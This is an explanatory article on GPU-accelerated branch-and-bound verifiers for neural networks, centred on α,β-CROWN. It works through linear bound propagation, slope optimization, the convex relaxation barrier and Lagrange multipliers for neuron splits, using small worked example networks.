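# GPU-accelerated branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks: α,β-CROWN and related tools

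## The verification problem and how linear bounds prove it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a chosen region. Testing can miss failures because it checks only individual inputs. Researchers work on verification partly because image classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs that differ imperceptibly from a correctly classified one but receive a different label. Engineers also want to use networks in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong output can kill people.

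A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. Since about 2020, the strongest verifiers have shared a design in which a search divides the problem into many smaller ones and a graphics processor (GPU) quickly computes a guaranteed estimate for thousands of them at once. The best known, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, every year from 2021 to 2026. CROWN is a 2018 method for passing linear bounds through a network, and α and β are two families of parameters that later work added to tighten those bounds.

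### What a verifier has to settle

The standard formulation of verification is a minimization problem. Let f be a network with a single output number and C a region of inputs. The property holds if f(x) > 0 for every x in C, which means that the minimum of f over C is above 0. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind α,β-CROWN, uses this form. An *instance* consists of a network, an input region, a required property and a time limit.

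In a robustness problem for an image classifier, x0 might be a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, and C the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. C is then a box in 784 dimensions. The network produces ten scores, one per digit, and f could be the score for 7 minus the score for 1. If the minimum of f over C is positive, every image in C scores higher for 7 than for 1. Eight more such proofs, one for each remaining digit, establish that the network labels every image in C a 7. The subtraction can be added to the network as a final layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains that any linear condition c·y > b on the outputs y can be written as a layer with weights c and bias −b, and that units that take a maximum can reduce AND and OR combinations of such conditions to a single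 output.

The formulation covers more than images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here C is a range of positions and speeds with five dimensions, far fewer than a box around an image has.

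A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every instance with either a proof or a counterexample (an input in C at which f is not positive). An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown". The usual incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum of f over C. The property holds if this bound is positive. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose to prove it.

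### Why exact answers are expensive

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, its pre-activation z, and then applies a nonlinear function. In most verification work that function is the ReLU, which gives the post-activation ẑ = max(0, z). The neuron is in one of two phases, active (z ≥ 0, so ẑ = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0, so ẑ = 0). If the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding its minimum is a linear program (LP), a problem with a linear objective and linear inequality constraints that can be solved efficiently. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ phase patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of a single ACAS Xu network.

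No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody has found a method that is fast on every input. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even with one layer and simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a step missing from an earlier proof and shows that the problem is still hard when the network uses only ReLU activations. These results concern the worst case, and in practice difficulty varies greatly. Bunel and colleagues found that properties that hold or fail by a wide margin are easy to settle, while those near the boundary are hard, and that changing ε changes the difficulty on the same network.

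One reason for the variation is that many neurons never change phase inside C. Suppose a verifier has proved *intermediate bounds* l ≤ z ≤ u for a neuron over all of C. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. A neuron with l < 0 < u is *unstable*, and only unstable neurons contribute to the combinatorial explosion.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP), which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can represent an unstable neuron exactly. In the encoding that Bunel and colleagues use, a variable δ is 0 or 1 and four inequalities hold:

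ẑ ≥ 0,  ẑ ≥ z,  ẑ ≤ u·δ,  ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces ẑ to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces ẑ to equal z. The problem is still hard, because δ must be a whole number. Now drop that restriction and let δ take any value from 0 to 1. The two upper limits on ẑ move in opposite directions as δ grows, so together they allow the most where they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). What remains is

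ẑ ≥ 0,  ẑ ≥ z,  ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities are the *triangle relaxation*. In a plot of ẑ against z, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU curve forms two sides, and the line joining its end points forms the third. The relaxation goes back to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), which added a linear approximation of the whole network to a search over neuron phases. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so it shrinks as the intermediate bounds tighten and vanishes once either bound reaches 0. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into an ordinary LP. Because the triangle contains the curve, the LP's minimum is at or below the true minimum, so the verifier is sound but incomplete.

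*Branch and bound* turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one. The search keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original instance. It takes one from the list and computes a lower bound for it. If the bound is positive, the search discards the subproblem, because it contains no counterexample. Otherwise the search picks an unstable neuron and *splits* the subproblem into two, one assuming z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0, so that the neuron is exactly linear in each. Both go back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. If the search finds an input with f(x) ≤ 0, it stops with a counterexample. The search can also split the input region, which Bunel and colleagues recommend for small networks with few inputs, but this is ineffective for images because they have too many dimensions. The process must end, because a subproblem with every neuron's phase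 fixed has no triangles left. However, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that some combinations of splits contradict one another. A bounding method that cannot detect the contradiction may never discard such an empty subproblem, so a search can go through every case and still be incomplete.

Until about 2020 most of these searches solved at least one LP per subproblem, and the LPs used up the allowed time. Bunel and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds per LP on an image network with 1,226 ReLUs. For a network with 4,804 ReLUs, they report more than 2 seconds per LP in one place and more than 5 in another. Even at the lower figure, fewer than 1,800 LPs fit in their limit of one hour per property, which is very few when the number of subproblems can double at each level of the search tree. Their variant that also used LPs to compute better intermediate bounds, for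 all layers at every subproblem, did worse and solved none of the easier image properties within 100 seconds.

### One backward pass of CROWN

The alternative to solving the LP is to relax each ReLU more crudely, with just one straight line below the curve and one above it. Then the whole network has a linear lower bound in the input x, and a few matrix products suffice to find it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable neuron the two lines are

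α·z ≤ ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α and never rises above the ReLU curve for any permitted α. Stable neurons need no relaxation, so both lines equal z if the neuron is always active and 0 if it is always inactive.

Layer i of the network computes z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, with ẑ⁽⁰⁾ = x, and layer L produces the output f. The pass starts at the output, where f = W⁽ᴸ⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾ holds exactly. At this point f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's post-activations plus a bias, and the weights form a row vector A with one coefficient per neuron.

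The next step replaces each ẑ_j in the ReLU layer with a line in z_j, keeping the total at or below f. If A_j is positive, the lower line replaces ẑ_j, and if A_j is negative, the upper line does, because neither substitution can increase A_j·ẑ_j. The result is a lower bound on f that is linear in the pre-activations z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Each coefficient is multiplied by the slope of the line that replaced its neuron, and a constant collects the intercepts, which only upper lines have.

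The pass then substitutes z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. This step is exact and amounts to multiplying the row of coefficients by the weight matrix. The bound is now linear in the post-activations one layer further back, the situation is the same as at the start, and the two steps repeat until only the input is left:

f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in C.

Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes no search. Each coordinate moves independently to whichever end makes its term smallest, so with the box centred on x0 and of half-width ε, the minimum is

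a·x0 − ε·(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

Similar closed formulas exist for regions defined by other norms. If the result is positive, the verifier has its proof.

The lines depend on l and u, so the intermediate bounds must be computed first. CROWN computes them by the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron's pre-activation as the output. The first layer needs no relaxation, the second uses the bounds of the first, and so on towards the output. These intermediate bounds take most of the computation. Bounding all n neurons of one layer means carrying a matrix of n rows back through the earlier layers, at about n³ operations per layer, so bounding all m layers takes O(m²n³) operations. The final pass for a single output carries only one row, and this difference affects how the search is run. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations compute the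 intermediate bounds at the start and then optimize only the final layer's bounds.

In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues set the slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. That area is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2, which is linear in α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that CROWN contains as a special case and that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). On networks with up to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the largest perturbation that CROWN could certify was 19 to 26 percent larger on average over 100 images, but CROWN took roughly twice the computing time. Minimizing the area at each neuron doesn't always give the tightest bound at the output, even in a network with only two unstable neurons.

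### Two small networks

Suppose the input is a pair (x1, x2) with both numbers between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and the upper line for each is ẑ ≤ z/2 + 1.

Network A is f(x) = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − x1 + 0.5. A ReLU network has no direct path from input to output, so the −x1 term comes from a third neuron with pre-activation x1 + 1. This pre-activation is never negative on this region, so the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. Network B is f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

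Both networks have a true minimum of 0.5, so the property f > 0 holds for both. In network A, the two ReLU terms sum to at least 0 and at least z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so after subtracting x1 the remainder is at least |x1|, and the minimum is 0.5 at the origin. In network B, the sum of the two ReLUs is convex, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. That maximum is 2, so the minimum of f is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

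Now run the backward pass on network A. The coefficients of both ReLUs are +1, so both neurons get their lower lines, with slopes α1 and α2, and substituting z1 and z2 gives

f(x) ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

With slopes of 0 or 1 there are four cases, and none of them is good enough:

| α1, α2 | Linear lower bound | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
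| 1, 1 | x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | x2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | −x2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |

CROWN's own rule selects the second row, since u = |l| = 2, and the verifier must return "unknown" even though the property holds by a clear margin. An LP over the triangle relaxation finds the exact minimum of 0.5, because it keeps both lower inequalities, ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ ≥ z, and only those two affect the minimum for network A. CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron, and slopes of 0 and 1 both give loose bounds here. Slopes in between can give tighter ones.

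In network B both coefficients are −1, so both neurons get their upper lines:

f(x) ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1.

The minimum over the square is again −0.5, at x1 = 1. This time the bound does not depend on α, and an LP over the triangles also gives −0.5. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both pre-activations and both true ReLU values equal 1, but the top side of each triangle allows a value of 1.5. The gap therefore comes from the triangle relaxation, and no choice of lower lines can close it.

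The linear bound is still tighter than the one from plain interval arithmetic, which passes only a lowest and a highest value from layer to layer. Interval arithmetic would put each ReLU of network B between 0 and 2 and give a lower bound of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. It ignores the fact that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs and cannot both reach 2 at once. CROWN keeps everything in terms of x1 and x2 until the end, so the x2 terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.5.

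Branch and bound verifies network B after two splits. The search first splits on z1. When z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the pass gives f(x) ≥ 1.5 − x1/2 + x2/2. The minimum of this bound is 0.5, so the search discards the subproblem. When z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x1 + x2 and the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which falls to −0.5 at the corner (1, 1), so the search splits again on z2. The network is then exactly 2.5 − 2·x1 when z2 ≥ 0 and exactly 2.5 − x1 − x2 when z2 ≤ 0. Both have a minimum of 0.5 over the square, so no subproblems remain and the property holds. Each of these minimizations ran over the entire square, although the assumption about z1 excludes half of it. This is sound because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. It did not prevent a proof here, but in deeper networks the excluded half can keep a bound negative, so later methods include the split constraints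 when they compute the bound.

### Why the pass suits a GPU and an LP solver does not

The backward pass runs fast on a GPU because it consists almost entirely of the same arithmetic applied to large arrays of numbers. The substitution through the weights is a matrix product. Choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron also reduces to arithmetic: the verifier separates A into its positive and negative parts, multiplies the positive part by the lower slopes and the negative part by the upper slopes, and adds the results. The final minimum is a sum of absolute values. The sequence of operations is the same for any input region and any splits, whatever bound values have been computed so far.

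A verifier can process many problems in one pass. A thousand subproblems of the same instance share the weight matrices and differ only in their values of l, u and α, so the verifier can stack their coefficient rows into one array and push them all back through the network together. It can do the same for a thousand images with one network. The original CROWN did not use this batching. Zhang and colleagues ran it in Python on a single processor thread, and it still produced a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute. They note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the exact answer for one input on a network of 300 neurons.

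The simplex method, which is the standard way to solve an LP and the basis of Reluplex, instead maintains a table of equations and a trial value for every variable. At each step it finds a variable outside its limits, exchanges its role with that of another variable that can still move, and rewrites the table. Each step needs the table from the previous step. Different subproblems also go through different exchanges, and different numbers of them, so a thousand LPs do not combine into one array operation. Xu and colleagues identify the computation each LP requires and the lack of parallelism as the limits on earlier branch-and-bound verifiers.

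Zhou and colleagues recently compared Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, with their own GPU routine for tightening neuron bounds under additional linear constraints during the search. They stopped Gurobi after ten simplex iterations. At comparable accuracy, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and the GPU routine 0.0028 seconds, a factor of more than 880. They ran the test themselves on a task they had designed the routine for, so the factor does not carry over to LPs in general. But even when stopped early, Gurobi was far too slow to call at every subproblem.

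The step from a formula for simple layered networks to a general GPU tool came with Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Before that, researchers derived and programmed the bounds by hand for each type of network: one paper for residual networks, another for recurrent ones, a third for Transformers. The authors compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when people worked out gradients themselves. Their library, auto_LiRPA, accepts a model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for neural networks, and derives the bounds without further work by the user. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the authors' collective name for CROWN and its relatives.)

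The library treats a network as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix product, an addition or a ReLU. Each node holds a matrix of coefficients, which starts as the identity at the output and zero everywhere else. For each node, the algorithm rewrites the node's term in the bound as a linear function of the nodes that feed it, adds the resulting coefficients to theirs, and resets its own to zero. In a residual network, one layer's output goes to two places, so the order matters. A counter holds each node back until all the nodes that depend on it have passed on their contributions. When no nodes are left to process, only the inputs still have nonzero coefficients, and these are the a of the linear bound. The paper proves that the result is sound for any graph without cycles, provided that the rule for each operation is sound. The paper also treats a network's weights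 as the uncertain input and bounds the output over a range of weights.

auto_LiRPA was built mainly for training networks that are easier to certify, and was demonstrated on DenseNet, ResNeXt and Transformer models. Its most useful property for complete verification turned out to be that its bounds are differentiable. PyTorch can therefore compute gradients for adjusting a bound's free parameters, such as the slopes α, just as it does for network weights during training.

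The poster for *Fast and Complete* by Xu and colleagues reports that CROWN-style bounds are about 100 times faster to compute than an LP verifier's, but tend to be looser. Looser bounds can force the search to split subproblems further. Splitting every remaining subproblem once more doubles their number, so seven additional levels of splits would multiply it by 128, which would more than cancel the speed advantage. CROWN-style bounds therefore speed up the search only if they are nearly as tight as the LP bounds.

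## Optimizing the slopes of the ReLU relaxation

CROWN sets the slope α of each lower line once, by a rule that depends only on l and u. A verifier can instead optimize the slopes to raise the lower bound on f. *Fast and Complete*, by Xu and colleagues, used this optimization in a GPU search, and later papers call the method α-CROWN.

### Every slope gives a valid bound

The lower line α·z never rises above the ReLU if 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, because α·z is then at most z when z ≥ 0 and at most 0 when z ≤ 0. The linear bound that the backward pass builds from such lines is therefore valid too. For any choice of slopes in this range, the number g(α) that the pass returns is at or below the true minimum of f, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

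The verifier can therefore improve the slopes by *projected gradient ascent* and stop after any step. At each step it computes g, uses PyTorch to get the gradient of g with respect to every slope, and moves each slope slightly in the direction that raises g. Any slope that leaves the range is reset to the nearer end, 0 or 1. The verifier keeps the best value of g so far, and once that value is above 0 the property holds. Stopping early doesn't give a valid lower bound when minimizing f directly over the triangles, because the unfinished result is above the LP's minimum and may be above the true minimum of f.

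Network A from the previous section shows the process. Its linear bound was (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5, and the minimum of this over the square is

g(α1, α2) = 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

At all four corners, where each slope is 0 or 1, g is −0.5. Gradient ascent from CROWN's choice of (1, 1) lowers both slopes equally, and with steps of 0.1 it proceeds as follows.

| Step | α1 = α2 | Linear lower bound | g |
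|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8·x1 + 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6·x1 + 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4·x1 + 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proof is complete at step 3, although two more steps bring g to 0.5, the true minimum. Any pair of slopes strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 proves the property.

The best slope here happens to equal u/(u − l), the fixed slope of the older Fast-Lin method, so Fast-Lin would have verified network A too. This match depends on the output weights. If the network subtracted 1.5·x1 instead of x1, its true minimum would still be 0.5, but the best slopes would be 3/4. Slopes of 1/2 and slopes of 1 would then both give a bound of 0, which is too weak to verify the network. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, which a rule based on l and u alone cannot take into account.

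With one hidden layer and fixed l and u, g is a concave function of the slopes, so small enough gradient steps lead to its maximum. In deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply one another, and Xu and colleagues note that gradient steps may miss the best values. While l and u stay fixed, even the best slopes cannot raise g above the value of the LP, which keeps both lower sides of the triangle, z and 0. The line α·z is a weighted average of these two sides, and the best weights give exactly the LP's value. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by matching α to a variable in the dual of the LP.

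### Optimizing the intermediate bounds too

The triangles shrink as l and u tighten, and each l and u comes from a backward pass with its own slopes. PyTorch can differentiate the final bound through l and u with respect to those slopes, so the same gradient ascent can adjust all of the slopes together. An LP solver cannot do this because, if l and u became variables, the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) would multiply and divide variables by each other, making the problem nonlinear.

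A third small network shows how much this can help. Network C uses the output of network A as the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer, z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − x1 + 0.5. The output of C is f(x) = z3 − ReLU(z3) + 0.1. (An always-active neuron can carry the z3 term outside the ReLU.) Since z3 is never below 0.5, f equals 0.1 everywhere. But with slopes of 1, CROWN computes the bounds l = −0.5 and u = 2.5 for z3, so the neuron counts as unstable, and its triangle relaxation allows ReLU(z3) to be as large as 5(z3 + 0.5)/6. At z3 = 0.5 that is 0.83 instead of 0.5, and an LP with these bounds gives a lower bound of −0.23 on f.

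Optimizing the slopes in the pass for l repeats the steps in the table above. After the third step, l is 0.1, so the neuron is stable and no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the bound on f is exactly 0.1. The LP with fixed bounds could not reach this value, even with more running time.

In principle, every neuron's l and u should each have their own slopes, because the best slopes differ from one bound to the next. Each neuron then needs two sets, each with one slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues calculated that a network with L layers of d neurons needs on the order of L²d² slopes. For four hidden layers with 1,000 unstable neurons each, that comes to 12 million. They therefore share slopes among the neurons of a layer, which reduces the order to L²d, or about 12,000 slopes in this example. Xu and colleagues had earlier used a single set for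 all the intermediate bounds and the final one.

Sharing slopes is sound, since any slope in the range is valid for any bound, but it makes the bounds looser. Suppose the second layer of network C also contained a neuron with −1.5·x1 in place of −x1. The original neuron's lower bound is tightest at slopes of 1/2, and the new neuron's at 3/4. A shared slope of 5/8 leaves each bound 0.25 below its best value. The joint problem is also non-concave, so the ascent may end at a local maximum, which can make the bounds looser but leaves them sound.

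Xu and colleagues plotted one 200-step run in which the optimized bound started far below the value of an LP built on unoptimized l and u, but soon overtook it. A new LP built on the optimized l and u gave a value only slightly higher than the optimized bound.

Wang and colleagues later measured the effect on verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a verifier proves robust, using seven networks, 200 images per network and no branching. On a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, plain CROWN verified 1 percent of the images, an LP with CROWN's l and u verified 3.5 percent, and joint optimization verified 14 percent. On the six networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, joint optimization verified at most 1.5 percentage points more than plain CROWN and at most 1 point more than the LP. It took seconds per image, while the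 LP mostly took minutes, but its verified accuracy on these six networks was still 7.5 to 43.5 points below the upper limit set by adversarial attacks.

In Wang and colleagues' full search, which also handles split constraints, joint optimization reduced the average time per instance from 140 to 118 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network and from 91 to 78 on another. On a third, easy network, it added half a second to an average of 5.2. The search recomputed l and u only for the neurons it had split, because they found that a complete update for every subproblem took more time than it saved. For some very small fully connected networks, they instead spent 80 percent of the time budget computing some of the intermediate bounds with a MIP solver before the search began, and found that the tighter bounds helped.

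### The convex relaxation barrier

None of this helps with network B, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), because its bound contains no α. The intermediate bounds cannot be tightened either, because l = −2 and u = 2 are already the exact limits of z1 and z2 on the square. The bound stays at −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU curve between l and u, so no other convex relaxation of each ReLU in terms of its own z alone can be tighter. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the triangle for z1 allowed a ReLU value of 1.5 instead of 1, because 1.5 is the ReLU's average when z1 is 2 three quarters of the time and −2 the rest. But z1 is −2 only at the opposite corner, (−1, −1), and no average that includes this corner can have x1 = 1. The triangle depends only on the range of z1, not on which inputs produce which values, so it allows a mixture that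 the network cannot produce.

Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit, which they call the *convex relaxation barrier*. It applies to every method that replaces each activation function with a convex function below it and a concave one above it, including CROWN, Fast-Lin and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than the tightest relaxation of this kind, which for the ReLU is the triangle. They also considered the Lagrangian dual, which keeps the exact ReLU constraints but moves them into the objective with multipliers. Under mild conditions, the best bound from this dual equals that of the tightest per-neuron relaxation.

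To find out how much the barrier matters, they computed the best bound that the framework allows for a range of ReLU networks. They solved two LPs for each hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, layer by layer, and then the final LPs for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Joint optimization of α cannot give a tighter output bound than this. It can beat an LP whose l and u come from a fast pass, as in network C, but no choice of slopes gives a tighter l or u than the layer-by-layer LPs do.

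The outcome depended heavily on how a network was trained. One MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples at ε = 0.1. At that ε, an attack produced a wrong label for 15.9 percent of the test images. A MIP solver with a one-hour limit failed to certify 34.4 percent, the best LP 61.6 percent, and the fast method of Wong and Kolter 71.3 percent. The LP's enormous extra computation therefore closed only a small part of the gap. On a network with the same layout trained against the relaxed bound, the exact robust error was 14.5 percent and the best LP failed on 17.2 percent. The barrier therefore matters most for networks trained without regard to verification, which includes most networks in practical use.

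One way past the barrier, used in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), is to relax each neuron over its inputs instead of over z, which needs no constraints over several neurons. In network B, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 on the square, and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. These bounds add up to 2, so f is at least 0.5, which is exact. The paper reports that a fast propagation method using such inequalities verified more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

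Splitting is the other option, and it was enough for network B. The barrier still applies inside every subproblem, but the search can keep removing triangles until the bounds are tight enough.

### The search in *Fast and Complete*

Xu and colleagues begin with 100 gradient steps on the original instance. If the bound is still negative, they start branch and bound, processing a batch of subproblems in each round. Each round splits one unstable neuron per subproblem, setting l = 0 in one half and u = 0 in the other. It then optimizes the bounds of all the halves together on the GPU for up to 10 steps, stopping early if the bound becomes positive or stops improving. Once 12,000 subproblems are open, a limit set by GPU memory, the search passes them to an LP solver.

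They compared this with BaBSR, the LP-based search of Bunel and colleagues, and also adopted its rule for choosing neurons. The tests used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 (Base, Wide and Deep) with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, and each instance had a one-hour limit. The table gives average seconds per instance, including for versions of the new search with one of its two main components switched off.

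| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with LP bounds | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| CROWN in batches, slopes not optimized | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimized slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimized slopes in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Without optimized slopes, the GPU search was slower than the LP-based BaBSR on every set. Its times were so close to BaBSR's that it probably relied heavily on the LP fallback. With optimized slopes, it was 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR even when it handled one subproblem at a time, and batching raised the speedup to between 4.5 and 44 times. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that optimized slopes improved verified accuracy only slightly without branching. A slightly tighter bound rarely decides a whole instance, but in a search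 it can eliminate a subproblem early, along with all its descendants.

The new search still had looser bounds than the LP. On the easy instances, which both methods always finished, it examined 2,589 subproblems on average, about 4.4 times BaBSR's 585. That corresponds to roughly two extra levels of splits, but the GPU was fast enough that the new search still took less time.

BaBSR timed out on 35 percent of the hard instances, 50 percent of those for Wide and 54 percent of those for Deep, while the new search timed out on 13, 8.5 and 1.6 percent. If each timeout counts as one hour, the averages understate BaBSR's true solving time and therefore the speedup. However, the labels easy, medium and hard are based on BaBSR's solving times. This favours the new search on the hard set, because an instance that is hard for BaBSR need not be hard for another method.

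The search still needed an LP solver because the backward pass ignores the assumptions that splits introduce. Xu and colleagues show this with a network of two identical neurons, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems with no unstable neurons. When the two neurons have the same phase, the pass returns 0. When the first is inactive and the second active, the network becomes f(x) = −x, and the pass returns −1, the minimum over the whole interval. The other mixed case also returns −1. Both mixed cases are empty apart from the point x = 0, but no neurons are left to split and no slopes are left to adjust, so the search cannot discard them without an LP solver.

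An LP includes the assumptions as constraints, so it detects the contradiction. Xu and colleagues prove that the search is complete if an LP solver checks every fully split subproblem for such contradictions. Their fallback at 12,000 subproblems covers these cases. When the LP settles a subproblem, the fallback then checks its parent, because settling the parent removes every subproblem beneath it.

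Even in a nonempty subproblem, the best slopes can give a weaker bound than an LP with the same l and u, because only the LP uses the assumptions.

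## Turning neuron splits into Lagrange multipliers

A split can make a propagated bound worse. With both slopes at 1/2, the backward pass proved that the output of network A is at least 0.5, and it needed no splits to do so. Suppose the search splits z1 anyway. In the half with z1 ≥ 0 the first ReLU equals z1, and the pass gives

f(x) ≥ z1 + α2·z2 − x1 + 0.5 = α2·x1 + (1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

The two coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the minimum over the square is −0.5 for every α2. It occurs at (−1, −1), which lies in the other half because z1 = −2 there. By symmetry, the bound for the half with z1 ≤ 0 is also −0.5 for every α2, at the excluded corner (1, 1). The true minimum is 0.5 in both halves.

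The pass uses a split to make one ReLU linear but does not otherwise enforce the split's constraint. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying control systems that contain neural networks, attributes this to the pass bounding each neuron independently. The same failure occurs in general optimization, where *GEAR* (2026) applies linear bound propagation and gives a one-variable example. The smallest x in [0, 1] with x ≥ 1/2 is 1/2, but a bound that ignores the constraint is 0 on every interval that contains 0, however finely the search divides [0, 1].

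### A multiplier for one split

Wang and colleagues solved this in β-CROWN by bringing each split into the bound with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a nonnegative number β that sets the weight of a constraint in the function to be minimized. For the split z1 ≥ 0, the pass subtracts β·z1 from its linear bound. Since z1 is nonnegative everywhere in this half, the subtraction can only lower the bound there, and the result is still valid. Outside the half, where z1 is negative, the subtraction raises the bound, which removes the false minimum at (−1, −1). The new bound is

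f(x) ≥ (α2 − β)·x1 + (1 − α2 − β)·x2 + 0.5 for every x in the half,

and its minimum over the whole square is

g(α2, β) = 0.5 − |α2 − β| − |1 − α2 − β|.

At α2 = β = 1/2, both coefficients are zero and g is 0.5, the exact answer. The half with z1 ≤ 0 works the same way with +β·z1, and the same values of α2 and β also give 0.5.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so projected gradient ascent can find β as it finds the slopes, resetting any negative value to 0. If α2 = 1/2, the bound is −0.5 + 2β until β reaches 1/2. With a step size of 0.1, β goes from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.4, and the bound rises to −0.1 and then 0.3, which completes the proof in two steps.

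For a split in the first layer, the derivative of g with respect to β is −z1 at the input where the bound is smallest, so β grows only if that input violates the split. In network B, the half with z1 ≥ 0 had its lowest bound, −0.5, at the corner (1, 1). There z1 = 2, which satisfies the split, so β stays at 0 and the bound does not improve until the search also splits z2.

Network A also shows why the split had made the bound worse. Before the split, the pass could multiply z1 by any slope α1 between 0 and 1, but the split fixed that slope at 1. With the multiplier, the coefficient of z1 is 1 − β, so setting β = 1 − α1 recovers every bound that was available before the split. β can also exceed 1, which makes the coefficient negative. A negative slope would be unsound as a lower line for the unsplit ReLU.

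### Splits in every layer

In a deeper network the search may have split neurons in any layer, and each split needs its own multiplier. Wang and colleagues record the splits of layer i in a diagonal matrix S⁽ⁱ⁾, with −1 for a neuron split as z ≥ 0, +1 for one split as z ≤ 0, and 0 for the rest. The vector β⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the layer's multipliers. For every input in the subproblem,

β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ 0,

because each term is a nonnegative multiplier times a quantity that the split makes zero or negative.

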